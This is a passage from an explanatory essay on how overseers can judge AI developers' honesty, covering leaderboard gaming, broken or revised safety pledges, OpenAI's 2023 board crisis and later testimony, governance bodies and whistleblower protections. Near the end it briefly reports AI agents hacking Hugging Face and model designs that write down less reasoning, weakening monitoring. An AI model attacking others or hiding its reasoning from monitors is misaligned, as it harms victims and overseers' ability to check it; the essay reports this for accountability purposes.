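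The researchers and LMArena disagree about how much a company gains this way. The researchers simulated the gain, but their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

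The researchers also entered one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is noise. That is correct, but a company that enters many variants and keeps the highest score benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. New votes might not close this gap, because voters may really prefer one version. LMArena regards testing several versions as a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

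LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. For companies that had tested more than ten variants at once, it promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. In an earlier reply, it stressed that it published scores only for models that companies went on to release. This disappointed Willison, because a company could still enter dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the others' scores unpublished.

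Singh and colleagues also note that nothing guaranteed that the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. According to Surge AI, a data company that sells its own evaluation services, Meta had tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick to win votes. When asked what time it was, this version replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Meta told The Verge in April 2025 that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. That may be a fair description, but anyone who chose the public version because of the score was relying on a test of a different version.

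Selecting the best of several results can inflate safety test scores just as it can inflate LMArena's popularity scores. LMArena's best reply is that further public votes can correct a model's score after release. That reply doesn't apply to safety tests, because hardly anyone outside a developer repeats them on fresh material, so a lucky result can stay in a system card permanently.

### Promises about what a developer will do

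An overseer should distinguish between false statements, broken promises and openly revised policies, though critics often call a developer a liar when it doesn't do what it said it would. A statement is false if it misdescribes the facts at the time, and a single document from that time may prove that. A developer breaks a promise if it doesn't do what it promised while the promise still stands, even if it meant to keep it. It openly revises a policy if it announces, before acting against the old wording, that the wording no longer binds it.

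#### OpenAI's 20% of compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort over four years. Compute means computing power, mostly specialised chips.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

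OpenAI maintains that it has kept its promise on compute. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company told five senators it would continue to uphold the promise, which it now described as 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. In the letter, OpenAI said it had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team.

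The original post gives this some support, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the compute to "superintelligence alignment" and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, while "safety-related research" could cover both kinds of work.

The 20% figure was just as vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate it. It could have meant 5% in each of four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. The four years end in July 2027, so on that last reading OpenAI still has time. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total compute has grown tenfold since then, 20% of the 2023 amount is 2% of the current total. On the available evidence, OpenAI seems to have broken the promise its own team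 thought it had been given. Outsiders can't establish whether it has broken the written pledge without seeing its usage records.

#### Google's late model card

Google's dispute was about what counts as a release. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised at the White House to publish safety reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In late March 2025, it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, claiming that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote a spokesperson who said that Google had tested the model before release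 and that documentation was "forthcoming".

Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarizing how it built and tested the model, about three weeks after the launch. A longer report followed in late June. Google justified this order by saying that it had released only a preview. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family becomes generally available. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that a spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had reneged "inaccurate".

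In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called Google DeepMind's delay in publishing a safety report "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports Google's answer that it was fulfilling its public commitments. The commitments, as Fortune quotes them, set no deadline, which supports Google's answer. But the public was already using the model, and any danger from it was present while Google still called it a "preview". The lawmakers reasonably asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Otherwise a developer can postpone its duty to report by choosing a label. OpenAI avoided the duty altogether for GPT-4.1, publishing no safety report on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

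The episode is also a small test of the unravelling argument. In April Google would not tell Fortune whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. A suspicious reader would have concluded that the institute hadn't. In August Google said it had. Google had withheld a fact that, if anything, favoured the company, although the statement Nolan quotes doesn't include the institute's findings.

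#### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outsiders review in certain circumstances.

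In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds, so it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company alone might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards the old policy would eventually have required. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

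Anthropic made this change publicly, before reaching the levels at which it expected the old requirements to become unworkable, so it revised the written policy rather than breaching it. But the announcement could have been more open. Anthropic discussed its reasons at length but never used the word "pause", so readers had to rely on the press or on outside comparisons, such as Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to learn what was missing.

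Many people understood Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a firmer promise than the written one. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Anthropic says in its announcement that it always planned the policy as a living document.

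A promise to pause is valuable because pausing is expensive. If a developer can withdraw the promise once it sees how expensive a pause would be, the promise was never much evidence of what the developer would do at that point, which is awkward for anyone who relied on it. Open revision is still much better for overseers than a quiet breach, because they find out in time to respond. But they have to keep reading each new version of the policy, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July.

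### What makes a statement more credible

OpenAI's pledge would have been more useful if it had specified an amount of chip time per quarter, the teams entitled to use it and a date for publishing the totals. Precision doesn't make a statement true, but it lets an auditor or employee who later sees the records determine whether it was. Recent pledges to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" will need to be equally specific, because employees of one company can have very different access.

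Pre-registration partly remedies selective disclosure. A developer declares in advance which tests it will run and what counts as a pass, and commits to publishing every result. In the example with five tests, where the overseer's belief in safety starts at 50%, four passes and one failure would raise it to about 92%, while three passes and two failures would lower it to about 36%. But a developer can run twenty tests privately and register the five it already knows the system will pass. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently as soon as a company submits a model, which is stronger because the company doesn't keep the record. For safety tests, the outside party would also have to keep the questions secret until the tests are run.

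People tend to believe an admission that hurts the person making it. They are right to do so if a dishonest developer would be much less likely than an honest one to make it. In its announcement, Anthropic says that its models now pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". Few companies would volunteer this about a product they sell. But the admission also helped Anthropic argue that fixed thresholds had stopped working, and some customers may take a warning about a model's power as a recommendation. Before giving an admission extra weight, an overseer should work out which of the developer's interests it damages.

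Penalties deter lying only in proportion to the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false safety statement would let a developer launch on time and earn an extra $100 million, with a 5% chance of being proved false. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion to make the lie unprofitable on average. At a 50% chance, it would only have to exceed $200 million. Governments have begun to treat companies as legally accountable for their safety claims, and California alleges that OpenAI's were deceptive. But penalizing only false statements gives developers a reason to say less and be vaguer. It would not affect a company that published the best of its 27 scores, released a model card three weeks late or withdrew a pledge with proper notice. Even for outright lies, the chance of detection depends heavily on whether someone who has seen the internal records is willing to talk.

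## Why people close to a developer come to distrust its leaders

Several people who had seen OpenAI's internal records eventually talked, some under oath. Many of them had come to distrust its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman says he is honest, and no court has decided whether he is, but the dispute has made an unusual amount of private correspondence public.

### The founders' doubts in 2017

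In September 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit that Elon Musk largely funded, and its founders were negotiating over a new company. On September 20, the scientist Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, both founders. The email became public years later in a lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it with the replies.

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, the better-than-human AI that OpenAI hoped to build. Musk had said he did not want that control. But he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while saying that he hated being one. They feared he would keep control when the time came, even if he did not yet intend to.

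OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Sam Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function". A cost function is what a machine-learning system is trained to minimise, so they meant that they couldn't tell what he was after. The reasons he gave for wanting the title of chief executive had changed, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

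Along with their criticisms, the email's writers praised Altman for standing up to Musk and admitted that the prospect of money had influenced their own decisions. They said they had kept quiet until then because they were afraid of losing both men as partners. Neither man's reply dealt with their questions. Musk answered the same day that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

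Sutskever and Brockman had noticed that the reasons the two leaders gave in private were inconsistent, which outsiders could not have seen. They did not accuse either leader of lying, though six years later Altman alone faced that accusation.

### The board dismisses Altman and takes him back

By 2023 OpenAI had a commercial arm, but a nonprofit board still governed it and had a duty to put the public mission ahead of profit. Besides Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the board had three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

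That autumn Sutskever discussed Altman with the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever sent the directors a memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent the memo in a disappearing email and did not send it to Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony from October 2025, he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

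On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. The board wrote in its announcement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023), but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Toner explained the decision in a podcast the following May, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. By her account, he had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but the four directors who dismissed him had all concluded that they could not believe him. This made their job impossible, because the chief executive was their main source of information about the company. In the October before the dismissal, two executives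 had described their own experiences with him to the directors and sent screenshots. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that senior leaders had complained to them of "a toxic culture of lying".

The directors told almost nobody in advance, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. As a result, they had not won over the staff or Microsoft, a major investor. According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it, the other directors were more supportive, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. He also recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the company's mission.

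About 95% of the employees then signed a letter threatening to move to a new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They told the board that "you have never provided any written evidence" for its allegations. The staff had no way to know what was in Sutskever's memo, and Sutskever himself signed the letter. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley left, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

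### What the outside review found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not a full report.

WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between him and the board. It did not attribute the decision to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).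 Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

The review is a weak answer to Toner, though OpenAI has treated it as one. WilmerHale also found that the board's original announcement accurately described its reasons, which confirms that the directors really had stopped believing Altman. The summary leaves open whether they were right to, and conduct that does not *require* removal may still justify it. The finding about product safety also does not contradict Toner's claim that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The directors may have been unable to trust his reports on any subject even if no particular product worried them.

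Readers of the summary have the same difficulty as readers of a system card, since the board that chose what the summary included had just expressed full confidence in Altman. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical forum post from 2024, says that companies seldom publish internal investigations and that a summary of this length seemed typical. That is a fair defence of OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't make the summary more informative.

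In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz raised further doubts in a long New Yorker investigation of Altman, which Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes extensively. Altman told them he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the review. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow and Marantz also drew on Sutskever's memo and on private notes by Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. They found no single piece of conclusive evidence in either. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

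### Testimony under oath

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded xAI, sued Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The case reached trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and Musk's lawyers made Altman's honesty central to it.

Sutskever testified on 11 May. A Reuters report carried by CNA said he spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's lying. His deposition suggests he was less methodical. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but did not think it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he collected the screenshots because the directors asked for them. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* also reported that he spent a year thinking about his concerns rather than gathering evidence.

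Accounts of the file's length differ too. In the deposition, Musk's lawyer called it a 52-page memo and Sutskever agreed. According to Zvi, the New Yorker reported seventy pages of Slack messages about Altman and Brockman. Sutskever wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman, which might explain the difference, though no source confirms this.

Murati testified by video. When a lawyer asked if she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always." She also said he had undermined her and set executives against one another.

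Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Altman, who took the stand on 12 May, disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said that in all his direct experience of Altman, "I feel that he's been honest with me." Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. Both men's testimony supports Altman's account, but Taylor joined the board only after the dismissal. Achiam spoke about his own dealings with Altman, and a leader who tells people different things may still be honest with some of them.

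On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, as Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports. The jurors therefore never had to decide whether Altman had lied to anyone.

### Five grounds for distrust

The insiders make five kinds of complaint: that leaders give overseers false reports, tell different people different stories, have conflicts of interest, skip safety steps, and want personal control. An overseer would need different records to check each kind.

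A false report does the most direct harm to oversight. Toner said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, but she has published no details. Her better-known complaint is that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman replied that nobody had expected much of the launch, that the model behind ChatGPT had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. His answer is reasonable unless the directors had asked him to tell them about launches, and no evidence has emerged that they had.

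Amodei's notes describe a statement that was easier to check because it was about the text of a contract. Under its charter, OpenAI might one day stop competing with another developer and help it instead, and Amodei wanted a planned deal with Microsoft to preserve this option. As the deal was closing, he found a clause that let Microsoft block any merger. According to his notes, Altman denied that the clause existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember this, and only the people in the room know what he said.

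Telling different stories to different people is harder to catch, because each listener hears a consistent account. Sutskever testified that Altman told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. In October 2023 Altman wanted Toner off the board after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. The New York Times reported that he told other directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported, more mildly, that Altman had left one director with a misleading impression. Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection of events. Sutskever also objected to the paper, which he thought close to "obviously inappropriate", and at one point supported removing Toner.

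A conflict of interest can bias a leader's decisions even if the leader never lies. Toner complained that Altman never told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said that it had temporarily put the fund in his name to get started quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it. Documents from the trial showed that he had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. Altman said he generally stepped aside from decisions where he might have a conflict, according to another Reuters report on CNA. This is the easiest of the five grounds to investigate, because a board can compare a list of a leader's investments with its minutes.

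According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same incident and identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted that he didn't know whether the model went through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. Murati's testimony is therefore evidence that Altman made a false statement about a safety review, but it does not show that the model skipped the review.

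The New Yorker reported that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about it from an employee as she was leaving a board meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings.

Concern about personal control also extends to xAI, because the main doubt in the OpenAI founders' 2017 email was about Musk, who now runs xAI. They objected to how much power he wanted, not to the direction of the research. They doubted his assurance that he did not want control, but they did not call it a lie. Altman later testified that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman was a defendant and a competitor by then, so his recollection should be treated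 with caution. The email is stronger evidence because its writers still badly wanted to work with Musk. Neither the email nor the testimony shows how he has behaved at xAI.

Many people leave AI companies for reasons other than their leaders' dishonesty. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he wrote that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). Someone can believe this of a leader who has never lied. Such a complaint gives an overseer reason to question the developer's priorities, but not yet to disbelieve its reports.

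### Should overseers share the insiders' distrust?

The argument for distrusting a developer's leader has three premises: insiders see more than outsiders do, several insiders distrust the leader, and nothing explains their agreement better than the leader being untrustworthy.

Insiders see more than outsiders do, but some of what they report is secondhand. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. His memo included a claim that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive. Toner later said publicly that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, the firm's co-founder, denied it, saying that he and his partners had only asked Altman to choose between two jobs. In his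 deposition Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". An overseer should give a lot of weight to Murati's account of what Altman told her and to Toner's account of what the board heard, but much less to what either says about events she did not witness.

The second premise depends on how many of the accounts are independent. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader habitually misleads colleagues, and that someone is three times as likely to accuse him if he does than if he doesn't. Three independent accusations would raise that chance to about 87%. If the second and third accusers are only repeating the first, it would rise to only about 43%.

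The accusations against Altman are only partly independent of one another. Those of Sutskever, Murati and the directors overlap heavily because they talked to one another before his dismissal. Amodei's account comes from notes he made at OpenAI, which he left in 2020. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for Altman for two years, wrote separately that Altman was always nice to him but "lied to me on various occasions". Even the separate groups may have borrowed from one another. The Amodeis reportedly described Altman's tactics as "psychological abuse", and Toner says the two executives used the same phrase in 2023.

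If a leader tells two people different things, they can find out only by talking to each other, which is a good reply to the complaint that people compared notes. A rule against comparing notes would protect leaders who tell people different things. A better rule is for each person to write down what they heard before they discuss it. A board could then see what each witness knew independently, and nobody would have to rely on one executive's screenshots.

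*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* offers a different explanation for the agreement, suggesting that a journalist could find five employees at almost any large company who would anonymously call the chief executive manipulative. This is a good reason to ignore a mere count of accusers. That includes the eight witnesses, Musk among them, whom Musk's lawyer cited when cross-examining Altman, since lawyers choose witnesses who help their client. However, the post also says that people should take seriously specific claims with evidence and named testimony from credible people, and it appeared two years before Murati and Sutskever testified at the trial. By Toner's account, all four directors other than Altman and Brockman had stopped believing Altman, which is hard to dismiss as the usual grumbling. One of the four, D'Angelo, later sat on the board that unanimously endorsed Altman in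 March 2024, so he either changed his mind or still thought Altman was the right leader.

Rivalry might also explain some of the accusations. Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all went on to found AI companies, and Musk already had one when he sued. But Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, the year before he left, and he testified that he still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so damaging the company could have cost him a lot of money. AI researchers who distrust their employer may also naturally start another AI company, in which case the distrust came before the rivalry. The proposed merger with Anthropic makes the directors' motives look more complicated, but by Sutskever's account it came up only after the dismissal.

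Murati is the hardest witness to assess. In September 2022 she complained to Altman in a private memo of constant panic and chaos, though she does not accuse him of lying in the published extracts. In 2024, while she still worked for him, her lawyer denied that she had tried to get him fired, and she told staff that they had "a strong and productive partnership". In 2026, when she ran a competing company, she testified that he was not always honest. She had reason to play down her concerns in 2024 and to exaggerate them in 2026, although lying under oath would have exposed her to a perjury charge. Her writing from the time would be better evidence than either statement.

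The letter from 95% of the staff should count in Altman's favour, because the signatories included senior leaders who worked closely with him, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Toner attributes the support partly to fear of retaliation and partly to a false choice between Altman's immediate return and the end of the company. Many employees were also about to make a lot of money from a share sale. These explanations are plausible, although Toner has an obvious interest in them. A stronger reason for doubt is that the signatories criticised the board's competence, its process and its lack of written evidence, but never wrote that Altman had been candid with the directors, which most of them were in no position to know. Sutskever had recommended Altman's dismissal and signed anyway because he wanted to save the company.

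The evidence makes it more likely than not that Altman misled colleagues on some occasions, but it leaves a lot of doubt about how often, how seriously and how deliberately. An overseer can act on that doubt without resolving it. In the earlier hospital example, even a 10% chance of a safe opportunity to cheat meant that the overseer had to be more than 90% sure of the developer's honesty, and nobody could reasonably be that sure after reading this testimony.

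The sensible response is to rely less on the leader's word and check more of what he reports. Some of the checks would have been easy. If Altman told Murati that the lawyers had cleared a model to skip its safety review, somebody could have asked the lawyers. Sutskever testified that he never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was at issue, and that he could not recall any director suggesting that he do so.

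## What boards and employees can do with what they know

In 2023 any OpenAI director could have asked Jason Kwon what he had told Altman about the safety review, but Murati was better placed to know there was a reason to ask. Directors and employees both check a developer's leaders from the inside, but directors tend to lack employees' knowledge of what to ask about, and employees tend to lack directors' authority to question executives.

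An internal check needs four things in order to work:

1. Information about the system and the company, from someone other than the leader under scrutiny.
2. Authority to stop or change something, or at least to get a hearing from somebody who can.
3. Independence, so that the person's income and standing do not depend on the leader's approval.
4. Safety from retaliation for using the other three.

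If one condition is missing, the others can be useless. A director who can halt a release won't do so over a danger she hasn't been told about. Independence also protects people less than it seems to. Toner did not work for Altman, but he wanted her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked.

### OpenAI's safety committee

The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appoints the members of the Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to chair the committee, and Altman left it. The committee's powers come largely from commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose its restructuring. The committee can demand safety measures and halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own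 risk limits. Its chair cannot be a director of the commercial company, but can attend that company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

The committee has a lot of authority, but it learns about new models mainly from briefings by the executives it is supposed to check. It is also only partly independent. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the commercial company's board. Outsiders don't see the committee's minutes or the briefings, so they can't tell how often it has asked for changes.

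### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives a comparable role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. It described the structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is meant to have five trustees and holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. When Anthropic set out the plan in 2023, it said sitting trustees would choose their successors.

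Anthropic's trust has no direct power over models or executives. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot itself dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and would have to install directors willing to do so. It would also have to install willing directors to stop a release. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would get advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company, but little is public about what the trustees learn about particular models or whether they have ever opposed the company's leaders.

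The directors have their own safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both would probably need staff or outside experts to interpret what Anthropic's engineers showed them. According to the same report, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls most board seats. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

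Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### Why the power to dismiss a chief executive can fail

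OpenAI's directors had undisputed legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but they couldn't make employees stay without him. An AI developer's value lies largely in its researchers, and once most of OpenAI's researchers had threatened to leave, the directors had to choose between bringing Altman back and running a company with almost no staff.

A chief executive who expects this can discount the threat of dismissal from the start. The directors could have made that threat more credible by writing down their evidence and securing a lasting successor and the support of a major investor, but this would have meant giving up the secrecy they relied on.

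Anthropic's arrangement could run into similar trouble. If the trust replaced the directors to remove Amodei, it would face opposition from founders and employees, the kind of coalition that brought Altman back. On Mowshowitz's reading, that coalition would have a formal way to override the trust. Some power to override the trustees is defensible, since they can make mistakes. Amodei also has only one of the seven votes that decide how the founders use their share, so he would need his co-founders' support.

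Powers short of dismissal are easier to use. A committee can delay a release for two weeks or order another test without forcing anyone to choose sides, and it can do so on a suspicion that would never justify firing someone. But it has to hear about the problem in time, usually from staff. OpenAI's board did not make that easy after Altman's return. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the outside review of his dismissal gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

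### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. Transformer reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company.

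Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it released them from the promise unless it was mutual.

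The secrecy particularly damaged oversight. An overseer who noticed that former staff rarely criticised OpenAI might have taken this as a good sign, without knowing that some had signed away the right to criticise it.

Two weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The employees asked companies for four commitments: no agreements that forbid criticism over risks; an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body; a culture that allows public criticism while protecting trade secrets; and no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The Star's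 *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports the request for protection from retaliation. OpenAI answered that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

The last commitment is the hardest for a developer to accept, because it lets an employee decide whether the other channels have failed. The signatories wanted it because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was not against the law.

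That April, OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers and was really fired for giving the board a security warning. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's claim that several dozen former colleagues confirmed such sharing was normal. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his departure.

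### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three more people who worked on safety: the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Wang had helped organise calls for slower AI development. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that both researchers worked on the company's inquiry into a July attack in which its AI agents, programs that act on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which investigated the attack from outside.

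Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what led up to the dismissals. During the summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar proposal at OpenAI and discussed it with a board member. He says that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with him. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs of the attack, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

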